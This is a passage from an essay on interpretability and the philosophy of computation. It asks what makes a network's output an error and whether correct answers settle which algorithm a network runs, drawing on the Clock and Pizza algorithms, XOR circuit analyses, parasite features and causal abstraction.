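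The first objection has less force for a network with a finite domain. If a network is trained to add modulo 113, its weights determine an answer to each of the 12,769 possible sums, and anyone can run the network on all of them to find out which function it computes. The second objection remains. T* is defined to return whatever the network answers, so no output can be an error relative to it. If a network trained to add modulo 5 answers 3 to 2 + 4, we can call this a mistake in addition or the correct value of T*.

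Kripke also considered the reply that a person is like a machine that embodies addition. He objected that a physical machine can break down, and that we can recognise a breakdown only if we already know what the machine should compute. Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of what it means for a physical system to compute a function can avoid this criticism without being circular. Even if he is right, the account could help with a network that errs only if it allowed for systems that compute a function imperfectly.

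### Whether a computer can compute incorrectly

Philosophers of computation have debated the same issue under the name "miscomputation". Gualtiero Piccinini requires any theory of physical computation to explain how miscomputation is possible. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the ways it can happen and count malfunction as only one of them. *Miscomputing Individualistically* holds that to miscompute, a system has to compute in a way that violates a norm. A computer with a dead battery has broken down but isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing at all.

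Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that miscomputation ever happens. He divides the supposed cases into design errors and physical malfunctions. In a design error, the machine follows its instructions, and the fault lies with whoever built, programmed or used it. His example of a malfunction is an electronic gate that should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its sensitivity drifts, and it begins to output 1 if either input is 1. Dewhurst argues that the gate now computes "or" correctly, because it follows the rule that its changed structure embodies.

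A trained network that adds incorrectly fits his category of design errors, because the hardware multiplies the weights correctly but the weights give the wrong sum. A true malfunction would be a fault in memory that made the network depart from its own weights. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) reaches the related conclusion that a program, as opposed to a particular copy of it, can have unwanted side effects but can't fail to do what it is supposed to do. On either view, "malfunction" is a misleading word for most errors networks make.

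Dewhurst accepts that people need some way to describe computations that go wrong. He discusses Tucker's distinction between a system's actual function, which its physical structure determines, and its proper function, which its designer's intentions or its history of selection determines. Tucker calls a mismatch between the two a miscomputation. Dewhurst agrees that such mismatches explain what people usually mean by the word, but would reserve the term "computation" for the actual function.

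### What makes an output an error?

The history of selection is another possible standard of correctness, besides the designer's intention. Training changed the weights to fit certain labels, so by this standard an answer that differs from a training example's label is an error. This works if 2 + 4 was in the training data with the label 1. If it wasn't, the training data fit addition and T* equally well, and the sceptic's question remains unanswered. The standard also gives odd results when labels are wrong, as some were in Swaroop's experiments, because a network that memorised a false label would count as having answered correctly.

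Simplicity seems to favour addition, since T* needs an extra clause for 2 + 4. Kripke rejected this answer for people, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses but doesn't determine what fact would make either of them true. It is more useful to interpretability researchers, who often face a choice between hypotheses, but it can't show that a network computing the more complicated function is making a mistake.

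The network's own structure may provide a better standard. Suppose one group of components computes the right answer for all 25 pairs, but a separate neuron, active only for 2 + 4, pushes the answer to 3. Switching off the neuron would make the network add correctly. This fact about the network would distinguish a general procedure from something that interferes with it, whatever anyone intended the network to do. We would have no such evidence if the same components produced all 25 answers and no intervention separated the wrong one from the others.

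I don't think the network's structure alone makes 3 an error, because the neuron is as much a part of the network as everything else, and saying that it "interferes" already assumes which answer is right. But the explanation doesn't need structure alone to settle this. It can describe a procedure that adds correctly and a neuron that changes one of its results, while the task T determines which result is wrong.

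## Does correctness on every input settle which algorithm a network runs?

Correct answers on every input can't show which algorithm a network runs, because every correct algorithm gives the same answers. For example, trained networks perform modular addition in at least two ways, both of which are exact in theory.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock adds the angles of a and b on a circle. The Pizza, which Zhong and colleagues discovered in networks that add modulo 59, starts from the midpoint between their positions. These midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza, while the Clock works with positions on the rim.

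On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 all give 1. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is close to the rim, in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 10 and 3 are in the same direction but successively nearer the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs that give 1 are on the same line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so a network can add by finding which line the midpoint is on.

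With A and B again standing for the angles of a and b, the midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

The line's angle is half the combined angle A + B, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values. If a point has coordinates x and y, |x| − |y| is positive on the horizontal axis, zero at 45 degrees and negative on the vertical axis, much like the cosine of twice the point's angle. Absolute values are easy for a ReLU layer, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score of a candidate with angle C is then

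|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C).

The Pizza's score for each candidate answer is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. The factor is the same for every candidate, so it can't change their order unless it is zero, which happens only if a and b are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock face. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, so an exact Pizza gives the same answer as the Clock on all 3,481 sums.

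The Clock and the Pizza have different margins, however. With a single circle, the Clock's margin modulo 59 is about 0.0057 for every sum. For the most nearly opposite pairs, the Pizza multiplies this by 0.027, reducing it to 0.00015. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b.

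Networks seem to compensate for this weakness during training. Each of the three main circles had a companion on which nearly opposite numbers became neighbours. By the end of training, the companions had little influence on the answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to handle the difficult pairs and later become unimportant because of the pressure to keep weights small.

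### Telling the Pizza from the Clock

The two algorithms need different operations. The Clock multiplies a value that comes from a by one that comes from b, as in cos A · cos B, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a transformer with ordinary attention and the Pizza in one whose attention always weighted both inputs equally.

"The Clock and the Pizza" introduces two measures to distinguish the algorithms. One, gradient symmetry, compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. A Pizza network uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same. In a Clock network, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the responses generally differ.

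The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the score of the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues group the sums by the difference between a and b, then divide the average standard deviation of the score within a group by its standard deviation over all sums. The result is 0 if the difference between a and b determines the score and close to 1 if it has no effect on the score.

| Measure | Network with constant attention (Pizza) | Network with ordinary attention (Clock) |
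|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Measuring gradient symmetry requires access to the embeddings, but measuring distance irrelevance requires only the output scores. So the scores contain some evidence about the network's algorithm that a list of correct answers leaves out.

Neither measure proves that a network runs a particular algorithm. Symmetric gradients rule out the Clock, but other procedures that start by averaging the inputs would also produce them. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the Clock network's circles, the correct answer's score varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suspect that the final scoring step is imprecise.

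Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. The same training data can therefore lead to different algorithms.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder scheme

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders can identify it. For example, many numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

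This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, so the network relies on approximate groups of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so the group within two places of 37 is 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. At frequency 35, neighbours differ by 42, and the group is 66, 108, 37, 79 and 8. Only 37 is in both groups. Real neurons respond to much wider groups, and more weakly toward the edges, so a network needs several frequencies to single out the answer.

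McCracken and colleagues prove that if a first-layer neuron computes a perfect wave, it is active on such a group. Neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain multilayer networks also look alike once each circle is renumbered so that neighbours are consecutive. This is evidence that the networks share more than their answers.

However, the scheme doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare the scheme to a search procedure that can store its list of places to visit in different ways and still be the same algorithm. The comparison is fair if we only want to know why a few frequencies are enough, but we need to know how the network combines a and b to predict which sums would fail first if someone rounded the weights to save memory. We would expect a Pizza network to fail first on pairs that are nearly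 opposite, but the Clock formula gives no reason for those pairs to be harder than others.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Zhong and colleagues could at least rule out the Clock for some networks, but standard tests may fail to rule out far more candidates, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Apart from the small random noise the researchers added, there are only four input combinations, and the network gets all of them right.

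Many logical formulas compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either is true. Researchers have counted 56 such formulas up to a fixed depth. Their intermediate variables differ, so they describe different computations inside the network.

The researchers first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

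They also worked in the other direction, starting from two of the formulas and looking for neurons that could carry the intermediate variables. After removing redundant assignments, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula. The alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem can be arbitrarily complex, but the maps here only label the activations of chosen neurons as 0 or 1. Restricting the maps' complexity therefore wouldn't be enough to make the explanation unique.

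These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits may differ by a single connection. XOR also has few inputs on which an explanation could fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it significantly further.

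As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also searched the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in those layers alone. The whole network is too large for a complete search, and no one has shown whether the numbers are similar for language models.

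### Algorithms on graphs

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which algorithm the network should have learned. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) remove this uncertainty by writing a known algorithm directly into a network's weights, so that they can compare it with a trained network of the same type. They distinguish effectiveness (how well the trained network performs) from faithfulness (how closely its internal steps match the original algorithm), so a network can be effective without being faithful.

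Graph neural networks process a set of points, called nodes, and the connections between them. Each node has its own activations and updates them using information from its neighbours. Breadth-first search suits this design because it spreads outward from a starting node and can handle many nodes at once. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before going back, so most nodes must stay unchanged at each step. Saldyt and Kambhampati found that networks learned breadth-first search more easily, even after controlling for the length and complexity of the demonstrations.

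Saldyt and Kambhampati's clearest example of how a good network could depart from its algorithm is Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. After each round, Bellman-Ford has a current best distance for every node. In the usual graph attention network, the lengths of the connections affect only how much weight a node gives to each neighbour, not the information it receives. Such networks learn the task well even though they have no natural place to add up distances. Saldyt and Kambhampati hypothesize that the lengths leak through the attention weights, or that the output layers calculate the distances at the end. If either is true, the network could return the right path without having the running distances that Bellman-Ford uses. They also propose a design change that gives the network a place to store the distances.

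### Parasite features

Interventions meant to show which algorithm a network runs can support the wrong explanation. In an algorithm, a variable takes its value from the input and then affects the output. *Parasite Features* shows how an alignment map can make unrelated parts of a network look like one such variable. The map needs a discriminative direction, along which activations separate inputs into groups, and a steering direction, along which changing the activations changes the output. It uses the difference between groups along the first direction to determine the change along the second, although the network itself doesn't connect the two.

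A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender. Suppose one coordinate of the model's activations records gender, with −1 for the man and +1 for the woman. Another coordinate controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are", and its value is −0.5 for both phrases. The gender coordinate doesn't affect the verb.

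A rotation can turn the diagonal between these two coordinates into a coordinate of its own. If we copy its value from the woman's sentence into the man's, the man's activations move from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5) and the model answers "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in the verb. In general, if a map reads along direction r and writes along direction w, the new activations are

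h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

For a rotation, r and w are the same, so the map has to use a diagonal. Other linear maps can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the change.

The researchers found a parasite feature in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. The same kind of map worked in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation did about as well, but the researchers don't know whether it also picked out a parasite feature.

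Checking the model's ordinary answers would show that it doesn't follow the gender rule, because the rule predicts "are" for the woman's sentence and the undisturbed model answers "is". This mismatch also reveals a gap in the paper's main theorem. According to the theorem, a suitable linear map exists if the two directions exist and the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation within them. The proof counts a swap within a group as successful if the output doesn't change, but that is right only if the output already matched the algorithm's. After a swap between two sentences about women, the model still answers "is", while the rule predicts "are". The theorem therefore also needs the network to agree with the algorithm on every input, a condition it doesn't state.

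### Carrying the one in two-digit addition

When an algorithm gives the same answers as the model, checking those answers can't show whether the model runs that algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, plausibly by adding the ones and the tens separately and keeping track of a carry. If so, copying the carry value of 0 from 18 + 11 into the model's computation of 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81.

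Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations. *Parasite Features* used the slightly more flexible map from the gender example and got the predicted answer in at least 96.6% of tests. But training the map to make the carry change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9 worked at least as well. With a change of 3, for example, 91 would become 88. No normal addition procedure uses a carry this way, so the success with the predicted change of 10 is weak evidence for the explanation.

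The researchers also removed the two coordinates they had found using the map. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs of coordinates. If the model relied on these two coordinates for carrying, we would expect a much larger drop. The test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what was removed.

In the carry experiment, the coordinates clearly separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but both kinds of sum lay in a region where the answer stayed normal. The answer changed by plus or minus 10 elsewhere, in a direction perpendicular to the one that separated the sums. In a control experiment on real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

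Together, these results are good evidence that the map found a parasite feature. They don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it may store one in a form the map can't detect. The researchers also don't have a complete definition of when two directions are causally independent. They offer conditions they believe are usually sufficient, so less obvious cases could remain open to dispute.

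### Implementation and prediction

One response is to accept that a network can implement many algorithms and to ask separately which of them explain its behaviour. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map from an allowed class. They call such a map a translation.

Their example is a circuit for the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The circuit checks only the first pair separately and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. However, the final answer and the first pair's result together determine whether the second pair matches, so a translation can create a variable for the second pair's result. To set the variable for the first pair without changing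 the one for the second, we would have to replace the function that computes the final answer.

If we allow such translations, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. Many people would object that the circuit doesn't really work that way. Geiger and colleagues think this objection is about explanation. They consider it true that the circuit implements the algorithm because this describes a way to control the circuit. But we usually also want to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined, and knowing that it implements an algorithm in this sense may not help us do that.

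Suppose a child learns the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and we then replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. If the child has a general procedure for comparing two objects, we can predict that the child will succeed with the arrows. Geiger and colleagues report similar evidence from language models, where variables found with linear maps helped predict performance on altered versions of a task. They expect such predictions to work only if the variables are part of how the model normally processes new inputs.

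This gives researchers a test that doesn't depend on intuitions about what a network is really doing. But it can't always distinguish between algorithms. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, and if it gets them all right, no unseen sums remain on which the Clock and Pizza algorithms could lead to different predictions. To tell them apart, we would have to examine the scores, damage the network or train it further. Geiger and colleagues accept that it is hard to ask for more than their definition provides if we only want to explain one fixed set of answers from one system. They also leave open which maps to allow, and expect the answer to depend on the system and the task.

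### Stricter tests or several explanations

Another response is to limit the maps or require more evidence. Allowing only simple maps rules out the enormous lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but parasite features show that even linear maps can mislead, and too tight a limit may hide variables that the network uses. A control like the one with the carry could help by testing whether a map can make the same variable produce effects that no plausible algorithm predicts. If it can, then its success in producing the expected effect is only weak evidence that the network runs the proposed algorithm.

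Choosing the simplest explanation didn't work for the XOR networks, because size alone could not single one out. The researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it in several ways. These requirements would rule out some explanations, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

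It may be easier to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm than to identify the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) change parts of one network that aren't involved in the task, which produces a variant with the same algorithm. They then check whether the original network's activations are more similar to the variant's than to the second network's. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be more similar in about half of the comparisons. The score ranges from 0, when the variant is always more similar, to 1, when neither is favoured.

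They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Pairs with the same algorithm scored much higher. The networks' activations could therefore be used to tell apart algorithms that accuracy could not.

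The known answers make this a good test, but the networks were built from written programs rather than trained from examples. The method also requires researchers to know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, and a mistake about this could affect the comparison. Even a reliable match would show only that two networks work alike, and researchers would still have to explain how one of them works.

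Finally, researchers can accept several explanations if each is useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only needs to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation either, as long as the explanations agree about whatever that person plans to do. The two XOR formulas give the same answer on all four inputs but have different intermediate results, so someone who wants to edit one of those results still has to choose between the formulas.
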